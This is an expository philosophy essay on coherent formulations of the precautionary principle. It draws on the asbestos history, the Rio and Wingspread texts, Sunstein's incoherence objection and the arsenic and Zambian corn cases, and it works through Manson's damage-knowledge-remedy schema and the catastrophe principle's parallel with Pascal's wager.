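# Coherent Versions of the Precautionary Principle

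## What a precautionary principle says

A precautionary principle is any principle that calls for measures against a serious threat before science has established the threat. The everyday version is "better safe than sorry." In public policy, the idea goes back to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the mid-1970s, and the United Nations apparently first recognized it internationally in the 1982 World Charter for Nature. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that at least fourteen international documents contained some variant of it. The European Union's treaty bases environmental policy on the principle, and France wrote it into its constitution in 2005. American officials have been more skeptical. In 2002 John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, said his government considered a universal precautionary principle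 mythical, like a unicorn.

The documents differ on what the principle is, and some name it without defining it. Philosophers and lawyers have therefore spent decades trying to work out a defensible version. Most start from cases in which waiting for proof caused harm.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is the standard example. Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making over a hundred products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers. A year later Montague Murray, a London physician, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs. The man told him that ten people had been working in his room when he started there, and that he was the only one still alive.

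*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in a European history of early warnings and late responses, traces what the authorities did next. Murray described his patient to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the story of the nine dead colleagues. In the same year, a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, again with little effect. The British Factory Department investigated in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

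In 1930 two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, published evidence that asbestos work caused the lung disease asbestosis. They had examined 363 workers and found it in 66% of those with twenty or more years in the job, and in none of those with less than four. The government introduced dust regulations in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them up to 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-exposed workers at a Rochdale factory. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months' exposure can cause it, and it takes about forty years to appear. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1998. Gee and Greenberg, writing soon afterwards, cite projections of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following decades.

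The long delay between exposure and disease made the evidence hard to interpret. By the time one generation of workers fell ill, dust levels had usually dropped, so an employer could blame the old conditions and call the new ones safe. Nobody could refute him for another twenty to forty years. Murray's reassurance in 1906 was an early example.

In *Too Little Too Late*, the historian Bartrip argues that those who blame the officials of 1906 rely on hindsight, because before the late 1920s there were only isolated references to the danger, unsupported by compelling medical evidence. He may be right about what the officials could have known, but that does not justify waiting, since a precautionary principle is meant for periods when compelling evidence is missing. Asbestos was also useful. It insulated boilers and lined brakes, and one writer claimed in 1919 that it could have prevented 95%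 of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. An early ban would therefore also have harmed people, at least where nobody had a substitute.

An often-cited estimate, from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, is that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 people. The Dutch government expected some 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. But most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so a ban in 1965 would have been a response to an established hazard. The estimate therefore measures the harm from ignoring proof more than the harm from waiting for it. Gee and Greenberg offer no such figure for the years before 1930, but they point out that the authorities could have surveyed workers' health and dust exposure at the time, which would have cost little compared with a ban.

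### Rio and Wingspread

Two short texts have shaped most of the later argument. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro that June. It applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Faced with such a threat, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective preventive measures.

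Read strictly, the declaration rules out only one reason for not acting on a warning, which is that the science is not yet certain. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much, because the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible, or because the country lacks the means, since the declaration asks states to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". Even if uncertainty is no reason to wait, there may not be sufficient reason to act.

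The other text came from a private meeting in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists to the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Their statement, which the network published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), says that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take "precautionary measures" even if some of the causal links lack full scientific proof. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, not the public. The signatories also asked for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected, and for an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

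Wingspread calls for action, whereas Rio only rules out one reason for not acting. Wingspread also doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective, and it shifts the burden of proof. In the asbestos case, officials bound by Rio in 1912 could not have cited the lack of certainty as a reason not to require inexpensive ventilation, but they could have given almost any other reason for not acting. Under Wingspread, they should have required some precaution, and the manufacturers would have had to show that their workrooms were safe. How much that would have helped depends on who checks the proof. Turner Brothers, the company that owned the Rochdale factory, found no excess of lung cancer in three studies of its own, but its doctor admitted that he knew nothing about statistics. When Doll did find an excess, the directors tried to stop him from publishing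 it.

### Weak and strong versions

Writers on the subject sort such formulations into weak and strong. A weak version is only the claim that lack of certainty is not a reason to put off measures against a serious threat. Principle 15 is the standard example. A strong version requires measures whenever serious harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. The World Charter for Nature comes close to this with its rule that an activity should not proceed when people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects.

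The Wingspread statement is usually classed as strong, but its wording also allows weaker readings. If only "some" causal links lack full proof, others may have to be well supported, and a "precautionary measure" could be a warning label as easily as a ban. In their announcement, the organisers went further and asked those responsible for an activity to vouch for its harmlessness. Critics of the strong version are attacking a position that the Wingspread text permits but does not state.

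The word "strong" also covers two demands, one about how readily a regulator should step in and the other about who has to prove what. MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, a comparison of nine formulations from 2004, argues that these belong on separate scales. A ban restricts an activity directly, while a shift in the burden of proof restricts nothing by itself and can be mild or severe depending on the proof required. For example, a manufacturer might have to show that the risks are not unreasonable, or that no harm will occur.

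In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Noah Sachs (2011) defends a milder principle that he calls strong. Under his definition, regulation should presumptively apply when an activity or product poses serious threats to health or the environment, even if scientific uncertainty prevents a full understanding of them, and whoever wants to go ahead must overcome that presumption. He argues that American drug licensing already works this way, whereas the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. Sachs would even let a company meet its burden by showing that its product's benefits exceed the costs. His principle is therefore much weaker than the strong version most critics describe, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to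 the other.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of certainty" covers several conditions, and decision theorists keep them apart. The definitions here follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A decision-maker faces risk when she knows the possible outcomes of her options and can give each a probability. She faces uncertainty when she knows the outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones. In a state of ignorance she does not know all the outcomes. (Everyday speech uses "risk" for any danger whatever, as do many of the writers on precaution.)

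Asbestos passed through all of these. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* dates asbestos as a known risk from 1930, when the Merewether and Price study gave rates for the disease. In the decades before, an official who had read Deane and Murray faced uncertainty, knowing what might happen to the workers but not how often. Mesothelioma was a matter of ignorance until 1959. No official could have weighed it before then because nobody had identified it as a possible outcome.

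The agency calls action against known risks "prevention" and action under uncertainty or ignorance "precaution". Its example of precaution under uncertainty is the 1999 European ban on antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. The danger of resistant bacteria had been plausible since 1965. Precaution under ignorance is harder to picture, since no one can target a harm that no one has thought of. The agency suggests long-term monitoring and attention to indirect signs, such as whether a chemical persists in the environment or builds up in living tissue. Measures against a suspected harm can also limit an unsuspected one. For example, strict dust control against asbestosis before 1930 would have prevented some of the later cancers.

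### Expected utility and maximin

The standard method for decisions under risk is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome, a number for how good or bad it is, by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. This method does not work under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unavailable. Several philosophers have proposed using maximin instead, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, without probabilities or numerical utilities.

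A small example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy brings out both the appeal of the rule and the trouble with it.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 7 | 6 |
| Second option | 15 | 5 |

The worst outcome is 6 under the first option and 5 under the second, so maximin selects the first. Suppose that the probability of Scenario 1 is 0.99 and the probability of Scenario 2 is 0.01. The expected utility of the first option is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99. For the second it is 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90. Someone who follows maximin here gives up eight units in a scenario that is almost certain to occur in order to protect one unit in a very unlikely one. The first option has the higher expected utility only if the probability of Scenario 2 exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. Raising the 15 to 1,500 would not change maximin's choice, because maximin compares only the worst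 outcomes.

This is a serious objection to maximin as a general rule, but it holds only if the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another and no important threshold lies between 5 and 6. If 6 meant bare survival and 5 meant ruin, the first option would look much more sensible. The example also supplies probabilities that a person under real uncertainty would not have. Defenders of maximin have therefore looked for conditions that limit it to cases where its caution is reasonable.

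Some precautionary principles are rules for choosing an action, as maximin is. Others govern belief, for instance by setting how much evidence a decision-maker needs before she accepts that a substance is harmful or safe. A third kind governs procedure, including how a decision should be made and who must prove what. The Wingspread signatories addressed procedure when they asked for an open process and moved the burden of proof.

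Critics answer most of these proposals with what the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the dilemma objection. They say that a weak version of the principle is trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking care. They also say that a strong version is incoherent, because precautions carry risks too. For example, a ban on asbestos brake linings in 1920 might have cost lives on the road. A strong principle would therefore forbid, in Sunstein's phrase, "every imaginable step". Can anyone state a precautionary principle that requires more than its opponents already accept but doesn't forbid the measures it calls for?

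## The charge that precaution forbids what it requires

Sunstein thinks no strong version can do this. The version he attacks requires a threat to have some minimal scientific plausibility, so one person's unsupported warning is not enough. Once a threat meets that requirement, the principle creates something like a presumption in favour of strict controls.

A more familiar objection is that such a rule would be ruinously expensive. Sunstein finds this incomplete. If guarding against every remote danger would impoverish a country, then poverty is a danger too, and the principle should require precautions against it. His own complaint is that the principle leads "in no direction at all". The argument can be set out in three lines:

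1. One must not take any step that may cause serious harm.
2. Regulating an activity may cause serious harm, and so may leaving it alone.
3. Therefore one must not regulate the activity, and one must not leave it alone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and mild regulation does not avoid this conclusion if it carries some of both dangers. Sunstein wrote in *Precautions & nature* (2008) that "the principle bans what it simultaneously mandates."

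The word "incoherent" needs some care here. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, separates three things that it might mean. The definition might contradict itself, but none of the usual formulations tells anyone both to take a measure and not to take it. People might apply the principle inconsistently, and they do, but they can do that with any principle. Or its instructions might conflict once one adds the facts about what regulation does. Only this last charge is serious, and it is the one Sunstein makes. (Martin Peterson's charge of incoherence, from 2006, is a formal proof that does not depend on the side effects of regulation.)

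Sunstein's argument therefore depends on the factual claim that both courses may cause serious harm. Ahteensuu points out that this could mean either that every action really does carry some danger, or only that nobody knows enough to rule danger out. The second claim is easier to defend, and it is all Sunstein needs against a principle that the mere possibility of harm can trigger.

The argument also assumes that a regulation counts as an activity that may threaten people. The Wingspread statement does not include this assumption, and somemight reply that the statement was only about factories and chemicals. But excluding regulations would be hard to justify, because an illness harms a person just as much when a regulation causes it as when a factory does.

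### Arsenic and new medicines

Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration had proposed lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, and the Bush administration had to decide in 2001 whether to go ahead. The old limit may have been causing as many as 112 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five people.

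The worst case under the old limit, taken by itself, favors the new one, but Sunstein describes two ways the stricter limit might also kill people. Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said in a television interview that parts of the West and Midwest had natural arsenic at 700 parts per billion or more. She said the cost of removing it had forced some water companies there to close, and their customers had dug private wells with even worse water.

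An expensive rule may also shorten lives by lowering incomes, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At $7 million per death, a $200 million rule would cause about 29 deaths a year, and at $50 million it would cause four. The new limit might save 5 to 112 lives a year, so the net effect ranges from 108 lives saved a year to 24 lost, not counting the effect of the wells.

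The income estimates are the weakest part of the case. Sunstein does not endorse any of them, and he cites two economists, Portney and Stavins, who thought such effects possible but unlikely. But a defender of the strong version cannot dismiss the estimates because of these doubts, since the strong version requires regulators to act on speculative evidence. Under that version, speculative evidence that an arsenic limit would cause harm should be enough to forbid the limit, even if similar evidence about arsenic is enough to require it.

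With medicines, the harm from regulation is more direct. An agency that demands long trials protects patients from dangerous drugs, but in the meantime it withholds good drugs from people who need them. Critics call this delay the "drug lag", and Sunstein asks whether extensive testing or the lack of it is the precautionary policy. The question is less of a problem for Sachs, whose milder principle lets the agency weigh a drug's benefits.

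### Why people fail to notice

Many governments believe they are following the principle, which is odd if it gives no direction. Sunstein's explanation is that people see only one danger, take a precaution against it, and never ask what the precaution might do. He draws on psychology to explain which dangers they see.

People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people lists of well-known men and women and asked which sex had more names. When the men on a list were more famous, people thought it contained more men, and likewise for women. Similarly, people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and then gradually lose interest. Most people can easily picture a reactor accident. Hot weather gets little attention, although a heat wave in Chicago killed over 500 people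 in 1995. Someone who asks for precautions against nuclear power may therefore overlook the coal that a country would probably burn instead.

People also tend to respond to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. His example is the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Residents took far more precautions than the odds warranted, and some of these involved extra driving. Sunstein thinks it highly likely that some of the precautions put people in more danger.

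The blind spot that matters most to his argument is that people overlook a regulation's side effects. They see the danger a ban removes but not what replaces the banned product. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a ban on most asbestos products. The court that reviewed it in 1991 noted that many of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer.

Sunstein adds that people dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and that many wrongly believe that nature is benign. Both tendencies make a new technology look worse than the problem it might solve.

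This is a plausible account of how someone could mistake an empty rule for a useful one. It does not show that any particular precaution was a mistake, and similar psychology can also be used to argue for precaution. Sunstein grants that officials can be short-sighted, that people are often too optimistic, and that they may play down a danger to avoid feeling anxious. The inspectors who left asbestos alone were not fixated on a vivid threat. A precautionary principle might then help correct these tendencies, even if nobody could follow it literally.

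Sunstein accepts that this is sometimes true. But he replies that health and the environment are often at stake on both sides, as with nuclear power, and that the people who would lose from a precaution may be just as easy to overlook. He mentions poor people who might benefit from cheaper, genetically modified food. He also cites a comparison by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found neither Europe nor the United States more precautionary overall. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, for example, and the United States about mad cow disease. Sunstein thinks this is to be expected, because no country can be highly cautious about everything.

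### The weak version and the dilemma

A defender could retreat to the weak version. Sunstein accepts it but calls it a truism, useful only against public confusion and interest groups that demand unambiguous proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon objects that the weak version merely permits precautions, so a government could comply with it forever without taking any.

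Steel calls the charges of triviality and incoherence, taken together, the dilemma objection. In the abstract of a lecture, *Robust Decision Making and the Dilemma Objection to the Precautionary Principle* (2011), he described it as perhaps the most common objection to the principle and said that critics who raise it usually recommend some form of cost-benefit analysis instead.

The charge that the weak version is trivial is the easier one to answer, because officials and companies have often violated that version by using uncertainty as a reason to wait. The British Factory Department did so with asbestos in 1912 and 1917, when it already had reports of deaths. Asbestos is one of fourteen case studies in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on early warnings. Sunstein himself says that doubt about the science, some of it manufactured by tobacco companies, held back the campaign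 against smoking. He also cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem.

The case studies are about warnings that turned out to be right, so we cannot use them to estimate how often it is a mistake to wait for proof. But a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the claim that everyone already complies, and there are more than a few. Some of these officials may have cited uncertainty when their real concern was cost. Even so, a rule against citing uncertainty would have forced them to defend their real reason in public.

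McKinnon's complaint is harder to answer. A government that stops citing uncertainty may still do nothing, for some other reason or for none. Steel replies that the weak version rules out any decision method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. If he is right, the weak version has more content than its critics allow, although it still does not determine which policy to adopt.

### Unequal risks

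Most defenders have concentrated on the charge of incoherence. In a 2011 book on risk and precaution, Alan Randall accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall argues that Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are typically about equal.

Most formulations mention serious harm, and this removes many of the conflicts. A factory inspector who required ventilation in 1912 would have cost the owners some money and harmed nobody seriously. A principle triggered only by serious harm would have required the ventilation without also forbidding it.

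But Sunstein's better examples involve serious harm on both sides. In 2002, for instance, Zambia refused thousands of tons of American corn because some of it was probably genetically modified. Ahteensuu quotes Sunstein's account, which includes a World Health Organization "conservative scenario" in which at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more corn. Requiring better evidence before the principle applies does not solve the problem either, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may meet the same standard.

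Sunstein's argument also applies when the risks are unequal. In Zambia, the precaution was probably much more dangerous than the risk it was meant to prevent. The strong version still has a problem in such cases, because it requires officials to act on each serious threat but gives them no way to compare two. Randall's observation helps only if the principle lets officials compare threats. He seems to accept this, since he says that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat.

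Sunstein would not object to such a principle, but he says that amending the precautionary principle in this way makes it much less distinctive and more like an ordinary weighing of benefits against costs. Randall's reply shows that the conflict is not universal, although Sunstein's phrase "every imaginable step" implies that it is. Where there is a conflict, officials have to compare the dangers, and a defender then has to explain how precaution differs from the cost-benefit analysis that the critics prefer.

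### Which danger counts

Sandin (2006), in *A Paradox Out of Context*, tries to remove the conflict without any weighing. He was answering John Harris and Søren Holm, who had argued in a paper on extending the human lifespan that the principle is incoherent. Sandin holds that a precaution is always against something, and that the context settles what that is. In his example, a doctor prescribes antibiotics before surgery as a precaution against infection. The prescription may also help resistant bacteria to evolve, but that is not the danger in question, so the principle does not require the doctor both to prescribe and not to prescribe.

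This seems correct as a description of how people talk, but it is less convincing as advice. Steel objects that nothing justifies making a decision in a context that leaves out plausible and significant harms. Someone deciding how hospitals in general should use antibiotics should consider resistance. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed because of the danger of resistance, so a side effect left out of one precautionary decision can be the reason for another. Steel adds that the reply helps the critics, since Sunstein explains the principle's appeal by people's tendency to focus on one threat at a time.

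Sunstein's conflict arises within a single question, because the strong version both requires and forbids the antibiotics even when applied only to the policy for all patients. This counts against a more charitable reading that Steel also considers, on which the conflict arises only because we can describe a decision narrowly, as a choice about one patient, or broadly, as a policy for all patients. Any decision rule might give different answers to those two questions, so on that reading it would be unfair to blame precaution in particular. Holm similarly maintained in his *Reply to Sandin* that the paradox remains even when one takes full account of the context.

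Sandin's point still holds as a requirement that anyone who invokes precaution should say which danger the measure is meant to prevent. Naming that danger makes it easier to notice the dangers left out, but gives no reason to ignore them.

### Duties not to harm

Other defenders accept that there are dangers on both sides but argue that these dangers differ morally. Most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue her. Philosophers express this by saying that negative duties, which are duties not to do harm, outweigh positive duties to do good. Stephen John uses this distinction to answer the charge of incoherence, as do John Weckert and James Moor. John argues that a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its weaker duty to benefit it. On this view, a regulatory decision that causes harm, such as approving a poisonous drug, is worse than one that causes people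 to miss out on a benefit, such as delaying a useful drug.

Steel replies that the distinction works against the usual purpose of a precautionary principle, which is to justify regulation. Regulating is something a government does, so if a regulation harms people, the government has broken a negative duty. But the case for regulating rests on a positive duty to protect health or the environment. A government that prioritized its negative duties would therefore have a reason to regulate less.

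The arsenic case supports Steel. Much of the arsenic that worried Whitman was natural, so a lower limit would have protected people from a danger that nobody had created, and the government's own rule would have led people to use the wells. Drug licensing fits John's view better. Nobody may sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so approval is the agency's act, and withholding it is arguably an omission. But then the answer depends on whether the law happens to require permission in advance. It would be strange if the same chemical deserved more caution under a licensing law than under a law that allows sales until the government objects.

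Steel's reply does not address another defence of the moral distinction. When inspectors made asbestos manufacturers control their dust, they were enforcing the manufacturers' own duty not to injure their workers. Such regulation can rest on a negative duty, although the duty belongs to the company and not to the state. This gives workers and neighbours a claim that a simple cost-benefit analysis might leave out. But this defence does not settle what to do when the regulation would harm other people who have done nothing wrong, such as patients or customers.

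### What a restatement must achieve

Ahteensuu suggests adding a clause that precautionary measures should not themselves plausibly impose an unacceptable risk on the environment or on human or animal health. This blocks Sunstein's contradiction, because the principle no longer requires a measure that fails this test. But if every available measure fails, the amended principle recommends no measure, and the original threat remains.

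A successful restatement must apply the same standard to a remedy's side effects as to the threat itself. Steel makes this a formal requirement called consistency. The restatement should then leave at least one course of action open, and preferably recommend one. In the arsenic case, that might have been the lower limit together with money to keep small water companies in business, so that nobody had to dig a well. The restatement should also specify what kind of harm counts and how much evidence is enough, and its reasons must not depend on which danger is in the news.

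These requirements deal with incoherence. To avoid triviality as well, the principle must require something that a government could otherwise refuse to do, which a bare permission does not. It must also differ from cost-benefit analysis in some cases, or critics can say that we already have a better version of it. Asbestos in 1912 is a reasonable test. Nobody then could have calculated how many deaths ventilation would prevent, so anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis would have had to invent its most important number. A good precautionary principle should require the ventilation anyway, and its defenders should be able to explain why the same reasoning does not automatically require the strictest possible limit on arsenic.

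## Damage, knowledge and remedy as the three parts of a principle

Anyone who writes such a principle has to decide what kind of harm triggers it, how much evidence it needs and what officials must then do. In a 2002 paper, *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version answers these questions and therefore has the same core structure. The damage condition, D, describes the harm. The knowledge condition, K, describes how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be. The remedy, R, is the measure that follows:

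> If an activity's possible effect meets D, and the link between the activity and the effect meets K, then decision-makers ought to apply R.

Nobody can follow this schema until someone fills in the letters. The damage might have to be serious, irreversible or catastrophic. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, report that Manson's suggestions for the knowledge condition include that the link between the activity and the damage is possible, that someone suspects it, and that it is reasonable to think it exists. The remedies that Turner and Hartzell (2004) report in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* range from stopping the activity to regulating it to funding research on alternatives.

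The Wingspread statement fits the schema easily, with any harm as D, incomplete proof as K and some precautionary measure as R. Rio fits less well because it prescribes no remedy. One of the nine formulations MacLeod collected consists only of a willingness to act before there is proof, and does not mention damage. Manson's claim that all versions share the structure is therefore too strong as a description of the texts. The structure works better as a list of what a version must contain before officials can use it.

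### One solvent under three principles

Trichloroethylene is a solvent that factories use to clean grease off metal. In 2000 the European Court of Justice let a Swedish ban on it stand. In a passage that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes, the judges mentioned how difficult it was to establish the level of exposure above which the solvent seriously endangers health.

Suppose that an official knows the solvent has caused cancer in laboratory animals. Studies of exposed workers conflict, and nobody has established a safe level. She might be working under any of these principles:

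| Principle | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Serious and irreversible harm | It is reasonable to think the activity causes the harm | Fund research on safer solvents |
| Middling | Serious harm | Scientists suspect the link | Limit workers' exposure |
| Strict | Any harm | The link is possible | Ban the solvent |

Cancer meets all three damage conditions. Under the mild principle, the official must decide whether the animal results make it reasonable to think the solvent causes cancer in people. If they do, she must fund the research, but workers go on breathing the fumes while it is done. Even this principle demands more than the weak version, since it requires her to do something. Under the middling principle, the animal results are clearly enough for suspicion, so factories must enclose their cleaning machines or improve the ventilation. The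 strict principle requires a ban. It would have required one before anyone tested the solvent on animals, because harm was possible then too, and it would also ban most of the solvents that might replace this one.

Dividing the principle this way makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about. A manufacturer who complains that nobody has proved the solvent dangerous is objecting to the knowledge condition. If he says that a few headaches do not justify a law, he is objecting to the damage condition. If he would accept better ventilation but not a ban, he is objecting to the remedy. Further toxicology might answer the complaint about proof but would do little to settle whether headaches justify a law.

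The three principles in the table are easy to rank because each is stricter than the one above it in every column. Many others are harder to rank. For example, one principle might ban an activity when it is reasonable to expect a catastrophe, while another requires a warning label whenever any harm is possible. The ban is the harsher remedy, but the labelling rule applies far more often, so neither principle is stricter overall. If each part has three settings, ordered from lenient to strict, there are 27 possible principles and 351 pairs. In 162 of those pairs, or 46%, each principle is stricter than the other in at least one part.

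*There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength. The paper describes several precautionary practices in navigation that cannot be measured against one another. The schema supports the more modest conclusion that one version is stronger than another if it is stricter in at least one part and no more lenient in the rest. Otherwise, calling a version "strong" leaves out which parts are stricter.

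### The catastrophe principle

Manson uses the name "catastrophe principle" for the combination in which the damage is catastrophic, the link to the activity is merely possible, and the remedy is a ban. Many people find this principle attractive when they think about a single danger, since almost any sacrifice seems justified to avoid a catastrophe.

"Possible" here means only that nothing anyone knows rules the outcome out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, and it is an extremely low standard. The trouble appears when one applies it to the remedy, as in this example about fossil fuels:

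1. Burning fossil fuels might cause a catastrophic rise in temperature, so governments must ban it.
2. A ban might cause an economic collapse, then a world war, then a nuclear holocaust, so governments must not impose the ban.

The war may well be much less likely than the warming, but the catastrophe principle makes no use of likelihood. The same problem arises with products that matter less to the economy than fossil fuels. For all anyone knows, a ban on a metal-cleaning solvent could set off a trade dispute that ends in war. People can invent a story like this about any ban, so the principle forbids every remedy it requires.

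Sunstein's objection depends on facts about what regulation does, whereas Manson's requires only that someone can imagine a disaster. Manson's objection is therefore harder to resist, but it applies to far fewer principles.

Adding a clause like Ahteensuu's about the side effects of precautions would not fix this principle. If the clause ruled out every remedy that might possibly cause a catastrophe, it would rule out all remedies, and the principle would never require anything.

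### Pascal's wager and its many gods

Manson compares the catastrophe principle to an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal that even a person with little evidence for God should try to believe. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if he does not, they lose little. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected utility, so the evidence hardly matters as long as God's existence is possible.

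The usual reply is the many-gods objection, that the wager is incomplete because it considers only a Christian God (Duncan, *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*). Turner and Hartzell describe a rival God who rewards people for fitting their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. If this God is possible too, and his rewards are infinite, then rejecting Pascal's reasons for belief also has infinite expected utility, and the calculation no longer favours belief.

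A little algebra shows how the objection carries over to precaution. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *b* the ordinary benefit of the activity. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the activity continues, and *q* the probability if the government bans it. The expected utility of continuing is *b* − *pL*, and the expected utility of the ban is −*qL*. The ban is better when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *b*.

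If *L* is infinite and both probabilities are above zero, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the comparison fails just as it does with the two gods. If *L* is finite, the answer depends on the difference between *p* and *q*. Suppose *L* is 1,000,000 and *b* is 100. If *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.0001, the left side is 900 and the ban is better. If we swap *p* and *q*, the left side is −900 and the ban is much worse. But someone who applies the catastrophe principle has established only that *p* is above zero, which is true in both cases.

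Manson concludes that a possible catastrophe does not oblige anyone to impose a remedy unless they know that the remedy will not lead to catastrophe. This requirement is too strict if knowing means ruling the possibility out. By the formula above, the ban can be worth imposing despite some danger if *q* is sufficiently smaller than *p*. His argument shows that possibility alone cannot settle the matter, but officials may still have reason to consider unlikely catastrophes.

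Some people have tried to use Pascal's reasoning to argue for precaution. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, argues that this reasoning gives self-interested reasons for precaution even to those who doubt the models that predict a global catastrophe. But Haller starts from actual models, which are better evidence than the absence of a disproof. An opponent therefore cannot answer him with an invented war. She would need a comparable model in which the precaution causes the catastrophe, and then we would have to weigh the two predictions against each other after all.

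Turner and Hartzell reply to Manson that the catastrophe principle is only one of many versions his schema generates, and that it has the weakest possible knowledge condition. The Wingspread statement, which requires a "threat", seems to escape his objection. They also think Manson missed a problem. If the knowledge condition is too demanding, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people want to use it. For example, an official who had to wait for settled evidence that the solvent causes cancer in humans would no longer need a precautionary principle by the time she could apply it.

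A workable knowledge condition must therefore fall between bare possibility and proof, and most later writers have tried to say where. Requiring more than bare possibility answers Manson's objection but not Sunstein's, since the danger of starvation in Zambia met that requirement.

### Adding to the schema

The only fixed element in Manson's schema is the word "ought", which Sandin makes a variable. He analyses precautionary principles along four dimensions: threat, uncertainty, action and command. On this analysis, a typical principle has the form "if there is a threat, and it is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory", but a weaker word may replace "mandatory". In his 2002 thesis, *The precautionary principle*, Sandin proposed that negotiators could use this format when trying to agree on a formulation.

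The command matters because it determines whether a principle permits precautions or requires them. The European Court of Justice has held that precaution "justifies" restrictive measures when studies are inconclusive but the likelihood of real harm to public health persists, provided the measures are objective and non-discriminatory. A definition from a UNESCO commission, quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, is stricter. When harm is morally unacceptable and scientifically plausible but uncertain, "actions shall be taken to avoid or diminish that harm." The two formulas have roughly similar conditions, but the court's allows Sweden to restrict the solvent while its neighbours do nothing, whereas UNESCO's requires every country to act. McKinnon's complaint that the weak version merely permits precautions is also about the command.

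Carter and Peterson think that Manson's knowledge condition also needs dividing, because an official's confidence in a causal claim is separate from the probability of harm stated in the claim. In their example, someone is certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and has weak grounds for believing that another has an 80% chance of doing so. It isn't obvious which activity she has more reason to restrict, and she couldn't decide using a single knowledge condition such as "suspected". They also cite a British government paper of 1990, which applied the principle where there were "good grounds" for judging that irreversible effects "may" follow from delay. This wording sets a fairly high standard for confidence but a very low one for probability, so someone who notices only one of the two phrases will misjudge how strict the policy was.

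Alan Randall's 2011 book on risk and precaution replaces Manson's descriptions with thresholds. If there is "evidence stronger than E" of a "threat more serious than T", officials should use a "remedy more potent than R". One advantage is that a principle covering one threat also covers any worse threat with equally good evidence. A principle that relies on a label such as "irreversible" might not. It could cover the extinction of a rare beetle but not the flooding of a city, which people can rebuild, even though the flood may be the greater disaster.

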